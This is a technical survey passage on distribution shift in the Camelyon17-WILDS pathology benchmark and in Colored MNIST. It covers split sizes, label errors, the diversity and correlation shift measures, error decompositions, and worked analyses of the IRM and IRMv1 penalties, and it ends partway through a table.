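Papers often call the validation and test hospitals the "fourth" and "fifth", but they are numbered 1 and 2 in the files. Someone who holds out number 4 by mistake will be testing on a hospital from the standard training set. The split sizes are a useful check on any copy of the data. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the official download server was unreachable, and that a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has exactly the same split sizes.

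#### Why ID accuracy may flatter

The ID validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Koh and colleagues provide no ID test set because in practice nobody would have labels for only a random subset of a slide's patches. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) nevertheless uses the 33,560 validation patches as its "in-distribution test set", so a paper's ID test accuracy may have been measured on these patches.

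The overlap between windows makes this worse. Away from the edge of a slide, each window overlaps 24 others, and inside a large tumour almost all of these are in the dataset. About 90% of the patches from these hospitals went into training, so a typical validation patch in such a tumour overlaps about 22 training patches, and the network has already trained on most of the image. Even a patch that overlaps no training patches shares its stain, scan and patient with the training data. Koyun, whose own ID sets have the same problem, treats the accuracy on them as an upper bound.

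Siddique and colleagues give some idea of how large the effect could be. They re-split the data from the three training hospitals by patient number and tested a convolutional network on three patients absent from training. It recognised 65.9% of the tumour patches and 98.9% of the normal ones, which would give an accuracy of 82.4% on a balanced set. Koh and colleagues reported an ID accuracy of 98.7% when they also used ID data to choose the model.

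The 16-point difference is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different networks and training settings, and three patients is a very small sample. The patient numbers also refer to the original challenge's artificial patients, so a split by number may not separate real people. Still, part of the usual gap between ID and test accuracy on this benchmark may come from new patients rather than a new hospital. The hospital seems to matter as well, since the same network's accuracy was 58.9% at hospital 1 and 67.6% at hospital 2.

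#### The most distinctive hospital

Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most different from those of the other hospitals. Test scores therefore probably underestimate accuracy at a typical new hospital.

It is less clear whether the test hospital is the harder of the two held-out hospitals. In the WILDS experiments, ERM classified 84.9% of patches correctly at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. But Koh and colleagues also stopped training when accuracy on the validation hospital was highest, which favours that hospital. Siddique and colleagues used neither hospital to select models. Their convolutional network did worse at the validation hospital, as the figures above show, but their transformer did better there, with 76.1% against 67.3%. The validation hospital has only eight patient numbers and the test hospital nine, so a few unusual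 slides could reverse the order.

### Does the drop come from the shift?

A lower score at the test hospital doesn't prove that the change of hospital caused the drop. The tumours on those ten slides might be harder to recognise, in which case a classifier trained on that hospital's data would do badly too. To rule this out, one would ideally train on a large set from the test hospital and evaluate on the same test images, but ten slides are too few for that.

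Koh and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment. They picked one of the ten test slides at random, added its patches to the training set and tested on the other nine slides. The slide held roughly 5,000 patches, about 6% of the test patches and less than 2% of the enlarged training set. Accuracy on the nine slides, averaged over ten runs, rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

The gain of 11.9 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be explained by differences between runs. The same kind of network classifies this hospital's tissue much more accurately after training on a little of it, so much of the original error was due to the shift. Koh and colleagues think a network could do even better with more data from the hospital.

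But they tried only one slide, and another might have helped more or less. We also can't tell from the experiment what the network learned from the slide, which showed the effects of the hospital's stain and scanner as well as its tissue. And 82.9% can't be a target for domain generalization, as 75% is on Colored MNIST, because the network had labelled data from the test hospital and could probably have done better with more.

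### Two leaderboard tracks

A researcher can raise the test score without improving the training method. Earlier work on a variant of the dataset closed the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by randomly changing the stain colours during training. Pretraining on other images may also help. If a new method is trained with either of these and plain ERM is not, readers can learn little about the method by comparing their scores.

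For this reason Koh and colleagues planned two leaderboard tracks for Camelyon17-WILDS:

| | First track | Second track |
|---|---|---|
| Colour augmentation and other stain-specific techniques | not allowed | allowed |
| Starting point of the network | random weights | random or pretrained weights |
| What it is for | comparing general training methods | finding what works best on this kind of tissue |

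In the first track, methods may not use prior knowledge about stains, much as they may not delete the colour in Colored MNIST. Most current work with pretrained pathology models belongs in the second track. Koyun's study, for example, includes models pretrained on up to 3.1 million slides.

Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on each track, instead of the usual three in WILDS, because results on this dataset vary so much. They also urge developers to use the test hospital only for the final evaluation. With a single test hospital, a method can easily become tuned to that hospital's stain.

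### What the benchmark leaves out of the clinical task

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal ones. On the benchmark, where half the patches are tumour, its accuracy is 90%, and nine out of ten patches it flags as tumour are tumour. On whole slides with 5% tumour, its accuracy is still 90%, but only about a third of the flagged patches are tumour. Labelling every patch on those slides "normal" would give 95% accuracy.

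The unlabelled patches that Sagawa and colleagues added come from 90 further slides per hospital. They couldn't balance the classes without labels, so they expect most of these patches to be normal tissue. If an adaptation method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data have the same share of tumour patches, that assumption is false here.

A pathologist has to decide whether a node contains any cancer, and one small deposit is enough for a yes, so false alarms on individual patches add up. A classifier that is right on 99% of normal patches would still flag about 100 patches on a tumour-free slide with 10,000 patches, and someone would need a rule for deciding that the slide is clean. The original challenge tested both this step from patches to slides and the step from slides to a patient's stage, but the patch benchmark tests neither.

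The patch score also gives small metastases very little weight. A metastasis 2 mm wide covers about a hundred times the area of one 0.2 mm wide, so it yields about a hundred times as many tumour patches. A classifier could miss every small metastasis in the test set and lose hardly any accuracy, although Litjens and colleagues note that these are the ones pathologists tend to miss.

Hospitals also differ in their patient mix. Some see older or sicker patients, and cancer subtypes that are rare at one hospital can be common at another. Camelyon17-WILDS can hardly test for such differences. The organisers chose slides by type of metastasis, balancing then removed any difference between hospitals in how common tumour is, and ten slides per hospital are far too few to represent its patients. All five hospitals are also in the same country.

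### Errors in the labels

The original team had reason to trust its labels. Besides using the second stain, it reviewed slides where the best competition entries disagreed with the official label, and corrected the labels of 3 of the 1,399 slides from the two challenges.

A later review was less favourable. Ling, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*, had a pathologist go through all 1,399 slides again and a senior colleague check the result. They corrected slide labels, redrew inaccurate outlines and added missing ones, and they show an example of a tumour region that the original outlines had missed. They also removed 49 slides altogether and published the remaining 1,350 as Camelyon+. The reasons for removal were:

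| Reason | Slides |
|---|---|
| Visible effects of earlier treatment, such as scarring or dead tissue | 26 |
| Parts of the slide out of focus | 12 |
| Poor quality | 4 |
| Unclear whether a region is cancer | 4 |
| Poor staining | 3 |

Most of these slides are difficult rather than mislabeled. Only eight of the 49 come from the publicly labeled half of CAMELYON17, which also includes the 50 outlined slides, so at most eight slides in Camelyon17-WILDS are on the list. The redrawn outlines matter more for a patch benchmark, but Ling and colleagues count slides, not patches, so they give no error rate for the WILDS labels.

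Ling and colleagues then compared twelve methods for classifying whole slides on the original and the cleaned CAMELYON17. The ranking changed somewhat, but the changes are hard to tell from noise. With one set of image features, the leading method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 77.4 to 74.5, and another method overtook it with 78.3. But each result comes from three runs, and the first method's score on the cleaned data had a standard deviation of 8.4 points across runs.

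Ling and colleagues also put the 49 removed slides back into either the training set or the test set. The slides made little difference in training in most cases, but they clearly lowered the scores when added to the test set. Ling and colleagues conclude that clean test data matters most. That conclusion is sensible for blurred slides. For the 26 slides with treatment effects, however, a lower score may accurately reflect how hard such tissue is to classify, and a hospital would still need an answer for those patients.

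*Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) already leaves out the 49 slides. Work on Camelyon17-WILDS generally keeps the original patches, and Siddique and colleagues (2026) used all 455,954. They also mention that the observers did not outline every isolated tumour cell, so some patches with tumour cells in the centre are probably labelled "normal".

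High ID accuracy is not evidence against such errors. If an observer missed a tumour region on a training slide, patches from that region are labelled normal in both the training set and the ID validation set, so a network that learns the mistake gets a higher ID score. At the test hospital, a network loses accuracy when it correctly detects a tumour that an observer missed.

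## Which kind of shift each dataset contains

In Colored MNIST, only the relation between colour and label changes between training and test. In Camelyon17, patches from a new hospital can have colours and textures that the training set doesn't contain, and it is less clear whether any cue's relation to the label changes too. A method designed to discard misleading cues is of little use on a dataset without any, so it makes sense to check for both kinds of change before comparing methods.

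### Two measures of shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes measures for two kinds of shift between domains. Diversity shift is how much of the data has feature values that occur in only one of the two domains, such as a stain colour that only one hospital produces. Correlation shift is how much the relationship between features and label differs between the domains, for feature values that occur in both.

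Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution and $z$ the features that don't determine the label, such as colour. Let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the distributions, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. The definitions are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

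Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either domain. Each value of $z$ counts towards only one of the two quantities, and the formulas imply that their sum can't exceed 1.

For Colored MNIST we can calculate both by hand. Red and green occur in every domain, so $\mathcal{S}$ is empty and the diversity shift is 0. About half of the digits are red in each domain. In the pooled training data 85% of the red digits have the label 1, but in the test domain only 10% do. The difference is 0.75 for each of the two labels, and it is the same for green digits:

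$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{2}(0.75 + 0.75) + \frac{1}{2}(0.75 + 0.75)\right] = 0.75$$

When the two colours are equally common, the correlation shift between two domains is the difference in how often colour agrees with the label. It is only 0.1 between the two training domains.

A small change to how Colored MNIST is built can replace its correlation shift with diversity shift. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) uses a version in which colour and digit are correlated in training, but every test digit is white. White never occurs in training, so the diversity shift in colour is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. A classifier that relies on colour still fails on this test set, but the cause is a missing colour cue rather than a reversed one.

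### Estimating them from images

For real images nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues let a network find them:

1. Draw equally many images from each domain, with the classes balanced.
2. Train a network to guess which domain an image came from, using eight features that it extracts from the image, together with the image's label.
3. Estimate how densely the images of each domain fill the space of these features.
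4. Draw 10,000 points from that space. Where one domain's density is practically zero, add the difference in density to the diversity shift. Where both densities are clearly above zero, add the difference in label proportions to the correlation shift.

The label in step 2 is essential for Colored MNIST because colour alone doesn't reveal the domain. Half of the digits are red in every domain, but a red digit labelled 0 probably comes from the test domain. The procedure also requires labelled test data, so researchers should use its results to choose or describe a benchmark, not to train or tune models.

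Ye and colleagues checked the estimates on versions of Colored MNIST with one training domain, where the colour rate was 0.1, and a range of test domains. The exact values in this table follow from the formula above:

| Colour rate at test | Exact correlation shift | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The estimates were 10 to 20% too low but in the right order, and the estimated diversity shift was 0.00 in all five cases. When Ye and colleagues coloured the test digits blue instead, the diversity shift rose to 0.93 and the correlation shift was 0.00.

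The estimated shift also depends on the network. On Colored MNIST, five runs with one common architecture gave correlation shifts from 0.58 to 0.68. Five runs with another gave 0.82 to 0.98 after the longest training, above the maximum of 0.8 that the original colour rates allow. We can therefore use an estimate to identify which kind of shift dominates, but small differences between datasets mean little.

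These are some of the results for complete datasets, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the same distribution | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita (camera-trap photographs) | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new test set for ImageNet, a large photo collection) | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

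Ye and colleagues conclude that Camelyon17-WILDS has mainly diversity shift and Colored MNIST mainly correlation shift, and they recommend testing methods on datasets of both kinds. They add that a larger measured shift doesn't mean a harder dataset.

The Camelyon17 estimate is poor, however. It exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1, and its error is nearly as large as the value itself. Step 4 divides by the estimated density at each point, so a few points in low-density regions can probably dominate a run's result.

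The correlation shift of 0.00 is weak evidence that Camelyon17 has no misleading cues. If the network finds features that separate the hospitals completely, no feature values are left in $\mathcal{T}$, and the correlation shift is 0 whatever the labels are.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose that a patch has a single feature, its darkness, and that normal patches in the training hospitals have darkness 0.4 and tumour patches 0.6. A classifier learns to call everything above 0.5 a tumour. A new hospital then uses more stain, which makes every patch darker by the same amount:

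| Change in darkness | Normal | Tumour | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| +0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

In both cases the classifier relies on darkness, a fragile cue, and labels every patch from the new hospital as tumour. With the smaller change in darkness, half of the shift counts as correlation shift, because a darkness of 0.6 meant tumour in training but means normal tissue at the new hospital. With the larger change, no darkness value occurs in both domains, so the whole shift counts as diversity shift.

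### Is there a misleading cue in Camelyon17-WILDS?

The most direct spurious correlation is between the hospital and the label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. The shortcut worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

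In Camelyon17-WILDS, half of the patches from each hospital show tumour, so a network that guesses the label from the hospital alone will be right only 50% of the time. Delzer and Bender use a different version of Camelyon17, in which they deliberately correlated the hospital's colours with the tumour label. A method that does well on their version can overcome that correlation, which the WILDS version doesn't contain.

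Some of the methods that people test on the dataset also require balanced classes. Galstyan and colleagues show that if the share of each class differs between domains, no single classifier can be perfect on features whose distribution is the same in every domain. For example, if half of the patches at one hospital were tumour and a tenth at another, features that separated the classes perfectly would have to be distributed differently at the two hospitals. It therefore helps to count the labels in each domain before adapting such a dataset.

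On this evidence, the new hospital mainly presents the network with unfamiliar inputs. But a cue can also predict the label within each hospital, and balancing the classes doesn't prevent that. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that stain colour is such a cue. They plotted the colours of tumour and normal patches separately for the three training hospitals and found that the two classes differ in average colour, so a network could classify training patches with a colour threshold, as in the darkness example.

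Gao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect accidental correlations when there are few training domains. In their model, each domain has some attributes that affect the label and others that don't, all drawn at random. Over many domains the two kinds are unrelated, but in a sample of three they will often be correlated by chance. For linear regression, they prove that the expected extra error on new domains, compared with the best possible linear predictor, is at least

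$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{k}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of training domains, $k$ is the larger number of domain-dependent feature dimensions, and $C$ depends on how strongly the domains vary and affect the label. With three hospitals and, say, thirty such dimensions, the factor in brackets is 0.9. More patches from the same three hospitals would not reduce it.

But the theorem doesn't carry over directly to Camelyon17-WILDS. In the theorem's model, the average label differs between domains, and a network can predict it by recognising the domain. Balancing the classes removes that difference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the classes are balanced, and they base their argument for this dataset on the colour plots.

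Those plots show that a colour cue is available in training, but not how much a trained network uses it or how it behaves at the test hospital. The cue may also be partly genuine, since tumour and normal tissue contain different cells and could take up stain differently at every hospital. If so, colour would still be informative, and the network would err by applying a threshold that only suits the training hospitals' stain.

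Koh and colleagues didn't balance the classes within slides, so a network could also learn the exact shade of a slide with a large tumour and use it to predict the label. This cue would work even on ID validation patches from the same slide, but not on patches from any other hospital.

Some experiments could separate these explanations:

- Train a classifier on nothing but the average colour of each patch. If it does much better than 50% on new slides from the training hospitals but not at the test hospital, colour is a cue that fails to transfer.
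- Take normal patches from a training hospital and give them the average colour of that hospital's tumour patches, without changing the cells. If many predictions switch to "tumour", the network relies on colour. Unfamiliar input can't be the reason, because the new colour is common in training.
- Fit a new final classifier to the network's features with labelled patches from the test hospital. If accuracy recovers, the features still contain the information about tumours and the old classifier used them wrongly. If it stays low, the features themselves have become less useful.

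Varying the stain colours during training could raise accuracy at a new hospital either by making colour a less reliable cue or by making the network familiar with more colours. A gain therefore can't show whether colour had been a harmful cue or the new hospital's colours were just unfamiliar. It would be better evidence of a harmful cue if models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse at the test hospital.

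### Dividing the test error into four parts

Galstyan and colleagues carried out a version of the last experiment in the list. They treat a network as two parts, a feature extractor and a linear classifier on top of it, and measure four error rates. The last column of the table applies their definitions to the original Colored MNIST, for an ideal network whose features contain both colour and digit shape but whose classifier follows colour:

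| Error | Classifier used on the features | Measured on | Original Colored MNIST, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E_0$ | the trained one | training domains | 0.15 |
| $E_1$ | the best one for the unseen domain | unseen domain | 0.10 |
| $E_2$ | the best single one for all domains together | unseen domain | 0.25 |
| $E_3$ | the trained one | unseen domain | 0.90 |

The test error $E_3$ is then the sum of four parts:

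- Underfitting, $E_0$, is the error that the network already makes on the training domains.
- Inseparability, $E_1 - E_0$, is the part that arises because the features no longer separate the classes in the unseen domain.
- Misalignment, $E_2 - E_1$, arises when each domain's features separate the classes but no single classifier suits all domains.
- Classifier non-invariance, $E_3 - E_2$, is what remains. A classifier that suits all domains exists, but training has found a different one.

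In the calculated example, these parts are 0.15, −0.05, 0.15 and 0.65. Inseparability is negative because reversed colour is right for 90% of the unseen domain's images, which makes that domain slightly easier. Classifier non-invariance accounts for most of the error, at 0.65.

Galstyan and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier can tell from the features which domain an image came from. Many methods try to make this impossible, because a network that makes no errors in training will also make none in the unseen domain if the features of each class have the same distribution in all domains. But a method can only enforce this condition on the training domains.

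### What went wrong on each dataset

Galstyan and colleagues call their digit task Colored MNIST, but it is a variant of the three-digit dataset in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, with random colour codes and no reversed colour rule. They used three domains for training and one each for validation and testing, and gave every digit a new colour code in each domain. A new domain therefore has codes the network has never seen, so this is largely a diversity shift.

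Almost all of the seven methods trained on this task learned features that were indistinguishable across the training domains, including plain ERM, which has no penalty for domain differences. The unseen domain was still easy to recognise from its features. Its classes were separable, but they occupied different regions of the feature space than in training. Misalignment and classifier non-invariance made up nearly all of the error, while underfitting and inseparability were close to zero.

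That error was usually above 0.8, although random guessing among three digits gives 0.67. The networks must have associated the new codes with the wrong digits, which could partly be due to the codes that the single validation domain happened to have.

The only method that succeeded penalizes statistical dependence between features and domain, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). At a suitable penalty strength, its features were indistinguishable across all domains, including the unseen ones, and its training and test errors were both 0.09. With a stronger penalty, the features collapsed and the training error rose. With a weaker one, the total error stayed above 0.7 throughout training but changed from underfitting to a mixture of the other three components, which could not be seen from the test error alone.

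On Camelyon17-WILDS, by contrast, methods that made the three training hospitals hard to tell apart also made the validation hospital hard to tell apart from them, so the invariance carried over to a new hospital. This didn't help, because the error didn't correlate with how distinguishable the hospitals were. For the models that performed well, the largest part of the error at the validation hospital was inseparability, meaning that even a linear classifier fitted to that hospital's own patches couldn't use the features to separate tumour from normal tissue well.

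This result favours the view that unfamiliar tissue images degrade the features over the view that the network only applies a colour threshold in the wrong place. In the darkness example, the classes remain perfectly separable at the new hospital, and all of the error comes from misalignment. But the result doesn't rule out misleading cues, because a network that learned the shades of individual training slides would also have features that are of little use elsewhere.

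Results at the test hospital were more mixed. In the first epochs (passes through the training data), classifier non-invariance made up the largest part of the error, so the features were still usable and the classifier was the main problem. As training continued, the hospitals became harder to distinguish, and inseparability grew and began to vary widely. This also happened with plain ERM. Gao and colleagues suggest why invariance across hospitals could do harm. Nearly half of the patients at one training hospital had a later stage of cancer than most patients at the other two, and cancer stage affects what tumour cells look like. Features distributed identically across hospitals may lose some of this useful information. Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear.

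### Frozen features

If training damages the features, one remedy is not to train them. Galstyan and colleagues took a network that had learned general visual features from ImageNet photographs without using their labels, by a method called BYOL. They froze its features and trained only a linear classifier on the Camelyon17 patches. These are the resulting error rates:

| Features | Training method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
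|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from random weights | ERM | 0.164 | 0.287 |
| Frozen | ERM | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| Frozen | ERM without weight decay | 0.097 | 0.070 |
| Frozen | Spectral decoupling | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| Frozen | GroupDRO | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| Frozen | IRM | 0.147 | 0.081 |

Weight decay penalises large weights, spectral decoupling penalises large outputs, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the domains with the highest error. With frozen features, ERM's test error fell from 0.287 to 0.077. This drop of 21 percentage points is more than three times the standard deviation between ERM runs in the WILDS experiments, so lucky seeds are unlikely to explain it. The choice of method mattered far less than the choice of features, and neither GroupDRO nor IRM improved on ERM.

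The frozen features still made the hospitals easy to tell apart. A model can therefore be accurate at a new hospital even if its features reveal which hospital a patch came from, and the theoretical condition for perfect transfer is sufficient but not necessary.

Galstyan and colleagues estimated that the lowest error any linear classifier could reach with these features was 0.123 at the validation hospital and 0.062 at the test hospital. The validation estimate must be too high, since ERM without weight decay reached an error of 0.097 there. They attribute the overestimate to imperfect fitting of the classifier used to make it. Despite its distinctive look, the test hospital was easier for the frozen features than the validation hospital.

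The whole gain can't be credited to freezing, because the two networks also had different architectures and only one was pretrained on ImageNet. Ye and colleagues trained all the weights of a smaller network, also pretrained on ImageNet. With ERM, its error on Camelyon17-WILDS was 0.053 (94.7% accuracy), lower than any result with frozen features in the table. The studies differ in other ways too, but starting with good features may matter more than freezing them.

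The two datasets also differed in how well accuracy on one unseen domain predicted accuracy on another. Galstyan and colleagues compared accuracy on the validation and test domains after each epoch. On their digit task, the correlation was 0.98 for the HSIC method, 0.80 for DeepCORAL, 0.73 for spectral decoupling and 0.31 for DANN. DeepCORAL matches the means and covariances of features across domains, while DANN trains the features to mislead a domain classifier. On Camelyon17-WILDS, they found essentially no correlation.

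How the datasets were built may explain the difference. Every new domain in the digit task differs from the training domains in the same way, by having new random codes, so a network that doesn't use the codes does well on all of them. But two hospitals can differ from the training hospitals in unrelated ways, and a network that works on one hospital's stain may fail on the other's. Because the dataset has only one validation hospital and one test hospital, we can't tell from it whether this lack of correlation is typical of hospitals or peculiar to these two.

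## Running invariance methods on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method that searches for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain. The network they trained with IRM mostly ignored colour, although colour predicted the label better than digit shape did in both training domains. Later experiments showed that this success depends on a particular training schedule and on how noisy the labels are.

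### From IRM to IRMv1

IRM divides a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every training domain } e$$

The solution is the pair with the lowest total loss among those in which $w$ is the best possible classifier for the features in every training domain.

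On Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps only colour violates IRM's constraint. For a red digit, the best classifier predicts label 1 with probability 0.8 in one training domain and 0.9 in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If the representation keeps only shape, the best classifier predicts label 1 for a high digit with probability 0.75 in both domains. A representation that gives the same output for every image also satisfies the constraint, but the prediction is then 0.5 everywhere and the loss is higher, so IRM selects shape.

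The exact problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains its own optimization problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty. They first considered fitting the best classifier for each domain and penalizing its distance from $w$. But in a small regression problem, this distance jumped at exactly the representation that drops the spurious feature, because each domain's best classifier gives the feature an ever larger weight as it shrinks towards zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ changes smoothly, so they penalized its size instead. They also fixed $w$, because a network could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing any predictions, by shrinking its features and enlarging $w$ to match.

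The result is called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the logit itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The penalty is positive whenever multiplying all the network's logits by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in some domain. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, still describes IRMv1 as the form researchers typically use.

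Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for a family of linear problems, invariance across the training domains extends to all domains if the training domains are numerous and diverse enough. The number required grows with the number of parameters. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that even a simplified Colored MNIST falls outside this family, because its noise flips signs, while the theorem assumes additive noise. The evidence that two training domains are enough for Colored MNIST is therefore experimental.

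### The penalty for colour and for shape

Suppose that a network uses one cue, which is right with probability $q$, and that its logit is always $+a$ or $-a$. With the multiplier $w$, its loss in a domain is

$$R(w) = q \ln(1 + e^{-wa}) + (1-q)\ln(1+e^{wa})$$

and the derivative at $w = 1$ is

$$a\,(\sigma(a) - q), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Since $\sigma(a)$ is the network's confidence in its chosen label, the penalty is zero when that confidence equals the cue's accuracy. The table applies this to the two training domains. The last row does the same for the best pooled predictor, which adds the logits of both cues.

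| Predictor | Gradient, +80% domain | Gradient, +90% domain | Sum of squared gradients | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Shape, $a = \ln 3 = 1.10$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| Colour, $a = 1.73$ | 0.087 | −0.087 | 0.0150 | 0.845 |
| Colour and shape (ideal ERM) | 0.058 | −0.058 | 0.0067 | 0.709 |

Rescaling the colour predictor can't remove its penalty, because a logit of 1.39 would suit one domain and 2.20 the other. But the penalty is small. Colour lowers the total loss by 0.279 compared with shape, so between these two predictors shape wins only if

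$$\lambda > \frac{1.125 - 0.845}{0.0150} \approx 19$$

A shape predictor beats the ideal ERM predictor only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. This threshold is higher because the ideal ERM predictor also uses shape, which makes its confidence more accurate. These thresholds come from comparing fixed predictors, and a network trained with a moderate weight can also end up between two such predictors.

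Small batches inflate the penalty, because squaring a noisy gradient adds the variance of the noise. For the shape predictor and a batch of 64 images, this adds about 0.0035 per domain, nearly half the colour predictor's true penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues give an unbiased alternative, which multiplies the gradients from two separate batches. Their Colored MNIST experiment avoids most of the problem by using all the training images at every step.

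### The 2019 result and a rerun

The code that Arjovsky and colleagues released trains a network with two hidden layers of 390 units for 501 steps. The penalty weight is 1 for the first 190 steps and then jumps to about 91,000. With a weight of 1, the penalty on colour is only 0.015, compared with an advantage of 0.279 in the loss, so the first 190 steps are in effect ordinary ERM. The final weight is more than a thousand times either threshold above.

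These settings came from a random search. According to Kamath and colleagues, the search covered penalty weights from 100 to 1,000,000 and switching points from 50 to 250 steps, and Arjovsky and colleagues chose the final settings partly by their accuracy on the test domain.

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, repeated the experiment with the same network and schedule and added two other penalties. V-REx penalizes differences between the training domains' average losses. Fishr, their own method, computes the gradient of the loss for each image and penalizes differences between domains in the variance of these gradients. They also tested every network on grey digits:

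| Training method | Experiment | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on grey test digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2019 | 87.4% | 17.1% | |
| IRM | 2019 | 70.8% | 66.9% | |
| ERM on grey images | 2019 | 73.5% | 73.0% | |
| ERM | rerun | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | rerun | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | rerun | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | rerun | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
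| Fishr, last layer only | rerun | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, feature extractor only | rerun | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

IRM again shows a large gain over ERM in the rerun. ERM's training accuracy is again above the 85% ceiling for new images, a sign that it memorized labels.

The grey digits test how well the networks classify by shape alone. ERM's network gets 71.0% of them right, so it can read digits well, but it relies more on colour than on shape when both are present. IRM's network does about equally well with and without colour, which supports the earlier estimate that it loses more accuracy to misread digits than to colour. It scores about five points lower than ERM's network on the grey digits. None of these networks was trained on grey digits, so the scores in the last column may be somewhat too low.

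Fishr has the highest test accuracy, 73.8%, when the penalty covers only the feature extractor. Ramé and colleagues take this as evidence that a method can reduce the effect of the shift without requiring one classifier to be optimal everywhere. But this network is 8.2 points more accurate on the test domain than on the training domains, whereas a classifier that ignored colour would do equally well on both. We would expect this gap from a network that classifies digits imperfectly and predicts the opposite of what colour indicates on about 11% of images. It is unclear why a penalty on differences between domains would produce this behaviour, since reversed colour is no more stable than colour. Fishr's 71.2% with the penalty on all weights is better evidence for the method because the training and test accuracies are within two points.

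### Zero penalty without invariance

IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by the same number would improve them. Kamath and colleagues show that a predictor can pass this check in every domain and still use colour.

They reduce each Colored MNIST image to two numbers, shape $x_1$ and colour $x_2$. These and the label $y$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error. In their example, only 10% of the labels are noisy, and the colour flip rates are 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training domains and 0.9 at test. Shape therefore predicts the label better than colour does in both training domains.

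Take a predictor $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Let $r$ be the correlation between shape and label, here 0.8, and $c_e$ the correlation between colour and label in domain $e$, here 0.6 and 0.5. The penalty in domain $e$ is zero if

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\, r c_e = w_1 r + w_2 c_e$$

Subtracting the equation for one domain from that for the other leaves

$$2 w_1 w_2\, r = w_2$$

If $w_2 = 0$, the first equation gives either the constant predictor, $w_1 = 0$, or the predictor we want, $w_1 = r$. But $w_2$ can also be different from zero, and then

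$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2r}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.8$, the weights are 0.625 and ±0.331. These are the losses, with the positive sign for the last predictor:

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss, flip rate 0.2 | Loss, flip rate 0.25 | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
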